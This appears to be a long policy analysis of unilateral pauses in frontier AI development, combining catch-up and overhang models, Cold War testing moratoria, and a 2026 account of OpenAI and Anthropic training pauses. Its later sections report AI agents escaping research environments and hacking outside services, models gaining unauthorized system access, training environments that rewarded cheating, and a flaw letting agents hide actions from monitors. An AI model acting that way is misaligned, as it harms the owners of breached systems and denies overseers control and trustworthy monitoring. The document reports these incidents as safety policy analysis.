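ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has already moved toward independent research. According to AI Under Heaven, its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying could close the gap but would make it hard to overtake. A pause that led other Chinese companies to invest in independent research would speed up a change that some already want. In the illustrative model, a rival that raised its own speed from 0.5 to 0.75 when the leader stopped would catch up in 7.2 months instead of 9.7, almost as quickly as one that had never depended on the leader.

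The argument from drafting is weakest when one company pauses and others in the same country do not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can all build frontier models without copying the leader, so an American rival's own speed is probably close to 1. Chinese companies would also keep most of the benefit of drafting, because they could copy the American companies that kept going. A company that pauses alone should therefore expect its strongest domestic rivals to catch up in about as many months as it was ahead, and Chinese companies to slow down much less than if the whole American industry paused.

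## When the pause is taken and what happens after it ends

A leader that pauses alone has limited time before its rival catches up, so it has to choose when to use that time. Suppose a company or state is six months ahead of a rival that never slows down. It can pause for six months now or save that pause for later, but if it pauses for six months both times, the rival will overtake it.

Opponents of an early pause argue that safety researchers can make better use of a month near the dangerous capability than of a month today, because they learn more from systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones. An early pause also lets the rival narrow the gap, which leaves the leader less time to pause later, when a pause would matter most.

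This argument assumes that the leader will stop later. By then its AI may earn far more money and its government may depend on that AI, which would make a pause harder to accept. The leader may also not recognize the dangerous point until after passing it. Legislators and inspectors need time too, as researchers do. Setting up an inspection agency can take years, so a government that starts with six months left may not finish in time.

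### A six-month lead

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each month of pause lowers total risk by 1 percentage point if taken now, or by 3 points if taken near the dangerous capability. A six-month pause would then lower risk by 6 points now or 18 points later. The leader might not pause later, so waiting is better if the chance that it will is more than one-third.

The lead may also have shrunk by then. The table shows how likely the leader must be to stop later if the lead might have fallen to two months.

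| Chance that the lead has shrunk to two months | Average lead | Chance of stopping needed for waiting to be better |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 months | above 33% |
| 25% | 5 months | above 40% |
| 50% | 4 months | above 50% |
| 75% | 3 months | above 67% |
| 100% | 2 months | never better |

The table assumes that the leader is equally likely to stop whether its lead is six months or two. In practice, it would probably be more willing to stop if it still had six months, which strengthens the case for waiting. Suppose the lead has an even chance of shrinking from six months to two, and the leader stops 60 percent of the time with six months left and 20 percent of the time with two. Waiting then lowers the risk by 6 points on average, as much as pausing now, although the leader stops only 40 percent of the time overall.

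Both calculations assume that the leader never regains the lead it loses during a pause. That is right if the rival advances at its own speed, but a rival that copies the leader falls behind again when the leader resumes. In the illustrative drafting model, with a lead of 7 months and a follower that gets half its speed from the leader, a six-month pause cuts the lead to 2.1 months. The lead is back to 4.9 months a year after the leader resumes, and 6.1 months after two years. Against an independent rival, the lead would fall to 1 month and stay there. An early pause therefore has little effect on the lead at the dangerous point if that point is years away and the main rival depends on the leader. The effect is much larger if the danger is close, or if the main rival is another company at the frontier.

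### When safety research is worth most

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether more productive safety research justifies waiting. The model covers an 18-month "takeoff period", from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The leader can fall 12 months behind its full-speed schedule before a rival overtakes it. Without a pause, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months.

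A pause helps only if the safety knowledge it adds prevents more danger later than the current system creates during the pause. If the developer does the usual amount of safety research and then resumes the same path at the same speed, a one-month pause at the start of the period reduces the total cumulative hazard of 1.39 by about 0.117. A later pause helps less because less danger remains for new knowledge to prevent and the current system is more dangerous to keep. The value of a pause falls to zero at month 15.9 and is negative after that.

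Pausing later is more favorable if safety research becomes more productive over time. The table shows a 12-month pause in which the developer moves the computing power used for capability research to safety research. In some rows, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, or half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies to the final systems.

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at month 0 | Fall in risk from the best start |
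|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Even if safety research becomes three times as productive, delaying the pause is not justified unless early knowledge also goes out of date. One reason is that productivity rises with capability, which grows slowly at first. Under Gan's formulas, safety research is only about 22 percent more productive by month 9.2 than at the start. Most of the improvement comes near the end, when little time is left to use it. When waiting does help, it lowers the risk by only about 3 points more than pausing at once.

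This is evidence against saving the whole lead for the last few months. It isn't evidence against waiting for takeoff to begin, because Gan's earliest pause starts when AI can already automate software engineering, which many opponents of an early pause would consider late. The estimate of how productive safety research would be is a guess, fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgment of how much a safety regime could lower the risk.

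A late pause also requires precise timing. In the last row's case, a developer that wants to keep the hazard rate below 0.15 a month must start its 12-month pause between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, it learns too little to make the final systems safe enough, and if it starts later, the hazard rate has already exceeded the limit. A developer that can't measure the hazard rate could easily miss this 2.3-month window.

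Gan's two-country model also includes the danger from a rival that keeps racing. A 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month takeoff period, with the freed computing power going to safety research, lowers the global probability of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent. Although the model favors early restraint, pausing as early as possible is not always best. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months, the best time to start is month 14.8, and the pause lowers the probability from 87 to 49 percent.

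In the same model, the risk ceiling that raises the global probability to 97 percent slows the leader mainly near the end. The follower can then catch up when both countries have very capable AI and the follower knows less about safety. A leader that waits until the end to slow down may therefore face two dangerous projects at once.

### Racing briefly before a pause

In Fudenberg and Koh's model with a rising safety threshold, a leader already above the threshold sometimes earns the most by racing a little further before it pauses. In their example, the threshold rises at 90 percent of the firms' top speed, and the hazard rate is 4.8 times the distance between the frontier and the threshold. The leader races briefly and then stops. Its rival races throughout and catches up during the pause. Both wait for the threshold to reach them and then keep pace with it.

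Racing before pausing can be the leader's best choice because the hazard grows with each step. Close to the threshold, the leader can add capability, and therefore profit, at a fairly low risk. The further the leader moves above the threshold, the more it gains by stopping rather than racing forever. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, the leader no longer has this reason to delay a pause, and it does best either to pause at once or to race forever.

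The leader's best choice can create much more total risk than pausing at once. Suppose the leader in this example starts 0.10 above the threshold. If it pauses at once, the probability of disaster before safety catches up is 2.6 percent. If it races to 0.12 before pausing, the probability is 13 percent. These distances illustrate the hazard formula and are not from Fudenberg and Koh's example. The risk rises this much because safety advances almost as fast as the leader, so the leader has to race for a long time to gain the extra 0.02 and faces danger throughout.

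A developer that promises to stop after one more AI system may therefore have a sound business plan, but it is not necessarily reducing the danger to others. In this model, once a leader is above the threshold, pausing immediately is always less dangerous to the world than racing first, provided the same restraint follows both. Racing first could lower total risk only if the stronger system sped up safety research, which the model excludes.

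### What accumulates during a pause

While one developer pauses capability research, factories keep making chips, companies keep building data centers, and researchers elsewhere keep publishing methods. This creates an overhang, a stock of computing power and methods that a developer can use all at once when the pause ends.

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that a developer needs four times as much of it to double its research speed. After a 12-month pause, a developer can therefore resume at twice its old speed. Suppose it covers all the remaining ground at this speed, and that doing so doubles the danger. With Gan's rates of safety learning, the outcome depends on how the developer used the year:

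- If all its computing power served customers, safety learning cuts the later hazard to 60 percent of its former size. The faster restart raises it to 119 percent, which more than cancels the gain.
- If it continued its usual safety research, the later hazard falls to 36 percent and rises to 71 percent after the restart.
- If it moved the freed computing power to safety research, the later hazard falls to 11 percent and rises to 21 percent.

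Gan's own assumption is more favorable to a pause. In that model, each step in capability is equally dangerous however quickly the developer takes it, and faster progress means less time with each dangerous system. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period would lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, but a pause that started after month 12.8 would raise it, because the developer would spend the year with a more dangerous system. Gan notes that an early pause could also add risk if the hazard rate rose more than proportionally with the speed of progress. This seems plausible, since people have less time to notice and fix problems when progress is fast.

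The timing of a pause also affects how fast the developer is moving at the final milestone, where the danger is greatest. Under Gan's formulas, a developer that pauses for a year at the start reaches that milestone moving 35 percent faster than it would have without a pause. If it pauses at month 15, it is moving 84 percent faster, because it has had less time to use up the overhang.

A developer can avoid the jump by resuming at its old speed. After a year of growth, Gan's developer needs only one eighth of its computing power to do so, down from half before the pause, and can use much of the rest for safety research. In that case, the overhang makes development safer. But a leader that has used up its whole lead on the pause restarts level with its rival, and will find it hard to keep so much computing power out of the race. It is more likely to restart slowly if it ends the pause while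 still ahead.

Limiting the growth of computing power during the pause would also reduce the jump, but it would leave less computing power for safety research, and a leader that did this alone might free up chips for its rival. New methods would still accumulate and add to the overhang, though it is unclear how much because estimates of software progress are so uncertain.

When two countries pause together, the leader's safety margin shrinks as computing power accumulates, even if the gap between their AI systems stays the same. In Gan's model, a follower that broke the agreement on the first day would need 12 months to catch the paused leader, but one that broke it after two years of growth in computing power would need only 5.7 months.

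### Proposals for spending a lead

The AI Futures Project has proposed several ways for the United States to slow its own companies. As Gan describes them, one is a temporary pause in which all computing power serves customers. Another reserves at least 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. A third requires developers to use nine-month-old AI models for their research. The last limits each company to a 1 percent monthly risk of existential catastrophe, as judged by outside assessors.

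Gan compares versions of these proposals in the two-country race. In Gan's version of the pause, the freed computing power goes to safety research. The table shows the shortest time the follower would need to catch the leader if the leader stopped at any point in the race. It also shows total risk under two assumptions about what happens when one country finishes.

| Leader's policy | Shortest catch-up time | Total risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Total risk if both projects run to completion |
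|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 9.9 months | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 0 months | 29% | 94% |
| 5% for capability research, 25% for safety | 4.5 months | 41% | 86% |
| Research with older models | 3.9 months | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 1.5 months | 97% | 99% |

The pause lowers the risk most if the first country to finish can make its rival's AI safe, for example by using its own AI for defense. But the pause uses up the whole lead, while continuous slow development keeps at least 4.5 months of it and does better than the pause if the rival's project stays dangerous after the leader has finished. A leader that isn't confident it could protect the world from its rival's AI therefore has a reason to slow down over a longer period instead of stopping once.

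The leader can also use its lead to bargain. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends "Plan A", in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan would prohibit the rapid progress that could follow if AI automated its own development. It would also make frontier research public and allow companies in several countries to reach similar levels of capability. The United States would give up much of its lead in return for Chinese restraint, which a unilateral pause does not guarantee.

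If the deal failed, the United States would have given up its advantage for only a temporary delay. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* notes that the American share of computing power would fall from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent in 2040, while China's would rise from 8 to 20 percent. China would also have the published methods.

A failed deal would also leave a huge overhang. Forethought calculates that total computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a self-reinforcing surge in AI progress about five times as fast. A surge that would have taken a year could then take two weeks in 2033 or less than a day in 2040. In Gan's model, speed depends less on computing power, so the surge would take about five weeks in 2033 or four days in 2040. A developer could also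 start using banned methods immediately, since the plan lets researchers study and publish methods that are too dangerous to use.

A unilateral pause is unlikely to last long enough to create an overhang this large. In Gan's scenario, computing power grows fourfold in a year, so progress after a one-year pause would be between 2 and 2.6 times as fast, depending on which of the two relations is right.

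Plan A would address the overhang by letting each country destroy the other's new computing power if the deal breaks down. The United States would put almost all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Forethought doubts that either country would carry out the threat. If China caught the United States cheating, it could destroy the American data centers and lose its own, or it could keep its own and race. Factories and robots could quickly replace the lost computing power, so the two countries would have to destroy those too, along with most of the physical economy.

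Forethought leans toward limiting chips and data centers first, while allowing slow progress through better methods. This would prevent most of the overhang, but it has two serious drawbacks. Developers may find it harder to understand systems that improve through new methods than larger versions of familiar ones, and new methods can leak to secret projects more easily than chips can. Forethought leans toward this approach mainly because it would be easier to reverse. Governments that find the limits too strict can build more data centers later, but destroying data centers that people had come to depend on would be much harder.

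## What rivals did when one side stopped

The models reach different conclusions about a pause partly because their assumptions about the rival's response differ. Several times during the Cold War, one government stopped testing or building a weapon and its rival had to decide whether to follow. AI companies faced a smaller version of this choice in 2026.

### Two pauses in nuclear testing

In March 1958, just after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing but warned that it would start again if the Western powers continued. The United States went ahead with a series it had already prepared, exploding 35 devices in the Pacific between April and August, its largest series up to then. President Dwight Eisenhower then offered to stop for a year from October 31 if the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviets resumed testing in September, but by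 early November they, the Americans and the British had all stopped, and none of the three tested again for almost three years.

The United States matched the Soviet pause in nuclear testing in 1958, but only after completing the tests it had planned, so the pause would have looked like a failure that summer. The Soviet example was probably not the only reason the United States stopped. Public fear of radioactive fallout had been growing for years, and a conference of Eastern and Western experts had just concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect most violations.

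Each side could easily detect explosions in the atmosphere but not the preparations for them. In July 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that testing would resume. He announced it publicly at the end of August, and the first test took place on September 1. The Soviet Union carried out more than 50 tests that autumn, including the largest human-made explosion ever. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the first Soviet test but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

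Like the cheating firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden acceleration, the Soviet Union gained a head start, which lasted more than seven months in atmospheric testing. President John F. Kennedy concluded in March 1962 that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspections. The moratorium may not have caused the burst of testing, though. The two sides were in crisis over Berlin, France had begun testing in 1960 without joining the pause, and Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume. But weapons laboratories on both sides had kept designing new devices, so both had plenty to test when the pause ended, similar to the overhang that can build up during a pause in AI development.

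The Soviet Union tried another pause in August 1985, under Mikhail Gorbachev, and kept extending it until February 1987. The United States never joined, though it could tell the pause was real. Its seismic instruments would have detected all but very small explosions, and in 1986 a private group of American scientists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. The Reagan administration wanted to test new weapons and check old ones, and it argued that the Soviets had finished a busy round of tests before stopping.

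The United States hardly changed its nuclear testing when the Soviet Union stopped. It carried out 18 tests in 1984, 17 in 1985 and 14 in 1986. The simplest models assume that a rival will neither slow down nor speed up, in which case a one-sided stop lowers the total amount of testing. The Soviet Union eventually gave up and resumed testing.

Gorbachev announced another one-year halt in October 1991. This time Congress passed a moratorium within a year, and the United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since September 1992. Verification had improved, but the larger change was that the Cold War had ended and the United States no longer saw much need for new warheads. The same offer had failed five years earlier because the United States still wanted the benefits of testing.

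### A program that grew in secret

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, ordered the destruction of American stocks and limited research to defense. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a treaty that banned the weapons but did not provide for inspections. Soon afterwards the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that hid a weapons program. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the Soviet program.

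The Soviet program is the clearest case of a rival expanding after the other side stopped, but it is doubtful that the American decision caused the expansion. The program dated from the 1920s, and Soviet scientists who wanted to catch up in genetics had found that military uses attracted money. Soviet officials also doubted that the Americans had really stopped. They could see the public announcement and the conversion of American facilities, but a weapons program can be hidden in ordinary laboratories. Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat and historian, suggested that the FBI added to these doubts by using a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American program.

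Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was hiding a biological weapons program, especially after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. But they learned the program's true extent only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989, about 15 years after Biopreparat began. Almost any strategy that relies on threatening to resume would fail if detection took that long.

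Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons carried little military risk even if he was wrong about his rival. His advisers considered the weapons unreliable in war, so the United States gave up little military advantage, and its nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. The renunciation also removed the danger of accidents in American weapons laboratories. A leader that expects AI to determine who dominates the world would give up much more by pausing.

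### Cuts that the rival matched in eight days

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from ground forces around the world and from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps but did not wait for an agreement. Gorbachev replied on October 5 with comparable cuts and a halt in nuclear testing.

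Both leaders had a reason to act whatever the other did. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, the Soviet Union was breaking up, and thousands of small warheads were spread across republics that might soon be independent. A stolen warhead would threaten both countries. The weapons had also lost much of their purpose once Germany reunified. This is close to a trust game, except that the leaders had already learned to trust each other and had signed a treaty on long-range weapons two months before.

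The 1991 cuts show that a one-sided step can work faster than a negotiation, which would probably have taken years. They are weaker evidence that the two sides complied, because neither country allowed inspections and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all of its promises.

Historians remember these cases because something dramatic followed, so we can't use their outcomes to estimate how often restraint succeeds. But in each case, the rival's own need for the weapon explains its response at least as well as the other side's restraint does. The weapons also earned no money for their makers, whereas an AI company that matches a rival's pause gives up sales.

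### Anthropic's promise to pause

Long before Anthropic had to consider pausing, its original Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures." The promise applied regardless of what competitors were doing, although Anthropic reserved the right to revise it if they did not make similar promises.

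Anthropic used that right in February 2026, in what GovAI calls the policy's most significant update. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors," Anthropic no longer promises to pause for lack of safeguards unless it has a significant lead. The appendix is also in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, just before the summer's incidents.

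Roussel and colleagues' model supports this condition, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model a binding commitment helps most when the lead is small, which is when Anthropic's promise no longer applies. The revision also removed an assurance that rivals could have relied on, since a rival that knew Anthropic would stop at a certain level of danger had less reason to fear being overtaken there. But there is no sign that any competitor slowed down because of the original promise, so it is hard to say that the revision made any of them less restrained.

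### The training pauses of 2026

The pauses of 2026 had little to do with this policy. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then paused part of its training. Anthropic held back some of its work after finding that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents.

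| Developer | What it paused | How long the pause lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks after the July incident |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Resumed by August 31 |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks for most, longer for some |
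| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until October 1 |

None of these pauses was a full stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the first pause. A September article in Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached its highest recorded level in mid-August, while the largest run was still on hold. Researchers waiting for one kind of training could evidently move to another.

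Even so, OpenAI said the restrictions were very expensive and delayed its frontier research. Its new monitoring also uses extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored models use. The monitoring is closer to pacing than to a pause, because it continues after a pause ends and so may slow OpenAI down for longer than the pause did.

On September 3, six days after restarting its largest run, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The model came from the company's largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Most of that training must have happened before the pause. The run restarted on August 28 was for later versions, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), so any setback from the summer would mainly affect those models.

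### What competitors could see and what they released

Competitors had little chance to match these pauses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned in July that the company had paused training, but OpenAI did not publish the pause's scope and length until August 18, after the two weeks were over. Anthropic described its own pauses on August 31, after most of the work had resumed.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also disclosed an earlier slowdown that outsiders could have missed. In April the company froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month after finding that some of them rewarded cheating. It flagged problems in more than 10 percent of the environments and reinstated those only after staff had fixed them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused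 some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) lists this reassignment among the company's responses to the summer's incidents, but Anthropic says the security effort behind it began in early April.

Rivals can't join a pause if they learn of it only after it has ended. OpenAI and Anthropic paused anyway because they wanted to repair their own systems and didn't need anyone else to pause.

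Competitors kept releasing models. xAI released Grok 4.6 on August 12, and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on September 2. Meta had also recently released Muse Spark 1.3 when Astra came out. In China, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Z.ai GLM-5.3 over the summer. During OpenAI's 11-day pause in September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. No company could have developed a frontier model from scratch in 11 days, so these releases reflect decisions made months earlier, much like the American tests in the summer of 1958.

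OpenAI's two training pauses, which lasted about 25 days in total, also had too small an effect on its position to measure. Even if OpenAI had made no progress during that time, a Chinese competitor advancing at OpenAI's full speed would have gained at most 0.8 months. Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models are too imprecise to show a change this small.

The loss of two weeks of training could matter more between American companies, which are closer together, but rankings are a poor way to detect it because they can change a lot with the choice of tests. When Astra came out, it scored the same as OpenAI's previous model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The programmer Simon Willison noted that it was 5 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and also trailed Muse Spark 1.3. A few days later, Artificial Analysis revised the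 index, and Astra and Fable 5.1 scored the same.

OpenAI's disclosure seems to have influenced Anthropic more than OpenAI's pause did. Anthropic wrote that the disclosure had prompted the investigation in which it discovered its own incidents, and it would probably have investigated even if OpenAI had never paused. Those discoveries led to Anthropic's pauses, and the two companies then built similar systems for detecting and stopping dangerous behavior. A leader can therefore make a rival safer by telling it what went wrong, without persuading it to slow down. In the three-term accounting, this lowers b, the rival's own risk of causing a catastrophe.

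### Did the pauses make AI safer?

OpenAI's first pause did not prevent another failure. In September, about three weeks after the company restarted its largest run, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused again on September 20 and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some escaped and reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws.

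OpenAI resumed training on October 1, without internet access, and reported that it had fixed the flaws. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use undetected by its monitors. On October 22, however, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year, which had found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

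Short pauses can help a company find and repair particular faults, a much smaller task than learning to control AI more capable than people. Nothing in the 2026 record tests Gan's estimates for a year-long pause devoted to safety research.

The pauses weaken the common claim that no company can slow down alone. The employees behind the "Pacing the Frontier" petition accepted that claim because of "intense competitive pressure," as Axios reported in July, but two of the leading companies then slowed down for a few weeks without losing their place at the frontier. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's pause and argued that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed delay. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that market pressure would help determine how long such efforts last. A company can wait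 two weeks for repairs without losing many customers, but it could lose more by waiting a year for a research result that may never come.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

On September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that tried to turn these separate decisions into a common policy. It proposed three steps. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them. Next, AI companies in democratic countries would coordinate their pace. Finally, governments worldwide, including authoritarian ones, would cooperate. Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

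Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman said OpenAI would match it, which is so far the clearest example of one AI company copying another's restraint. Embedded evaluators would help rivals learn sooner if a company secretly accelerated, and a company can admit them without slowing down. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right," but that statement doesn't commit his company, xAI, to anything. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

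The second and third steps are harder because each company would have to give up speed. Amodei would let democratic countries slow down only within their lead over China, which he wants to widen with stricter controls on chips and better protection against theft. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), he proposes possible agreements with China ranging from bans on certain dangerous uses to limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Any agreement would need either strong verification or a scope narrow enough that a country could survive the other's cheating. He thinks a broad limit on the speed of development would be much harder because the temptation to break it could be enormous.

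The American government rejected a slowdown. President Trump argued that the United States must not lose its lead and that "whoever wins AI wins." House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would lose the country its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to be accountable for what they build, but he also put staying ahead of China first. In Roussel and colleagues' model, these are the views of a player with a high W, who places little value on losing the race safely.

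Chinese commentators saw the calls for restraint as a tactic. Qi (2026) collected several such reactions in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, written for the Global Times, a state-run newspaper. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings about runaway AI a cover for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. The Foreign Ministry replied more mildly, criticizing fear-mongering and confrontation and calling for all countries to develop AI openly and for the common good.

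A state newspaper chooses which experts to quote, so these comments are better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese AI companies were planning. They do point to a real difficulty with Amodei's proposal, which combines a promise of restraint with measures to hold China back. A rival that sees both has good reason to doubt the promise. The same problem arises in Richardson's equations if the leader cuts its arms but gives the rival a new grievance, because the grievance raises the rival's arms level while the cut lowers it. Dropping the chip controls might make the promise more believable, but it would also shorten the lead that makes a pause possible.

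### What the United States and China agreed

In late September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks about AI, which the American side named the "Super Intelligence Dialogue." Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the first meeting was due by November. Bessent said the talks aimed to set up a direct channel for the two countries to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

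Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The announced results contain no limit on training or the pace of development. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that on the same day, Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could restrain the technology.

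A warning channel could still lower total risk. If one country learned that the other's agents had escaped the way OpenAI's did, it could check its own systems, as Anthropic did in July. But neither government would learn from the channel whether the other had slowed down, and both would have to trust a competitor's reports. Competition over computing power also continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents abroad. After the meeting, Bessent said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).
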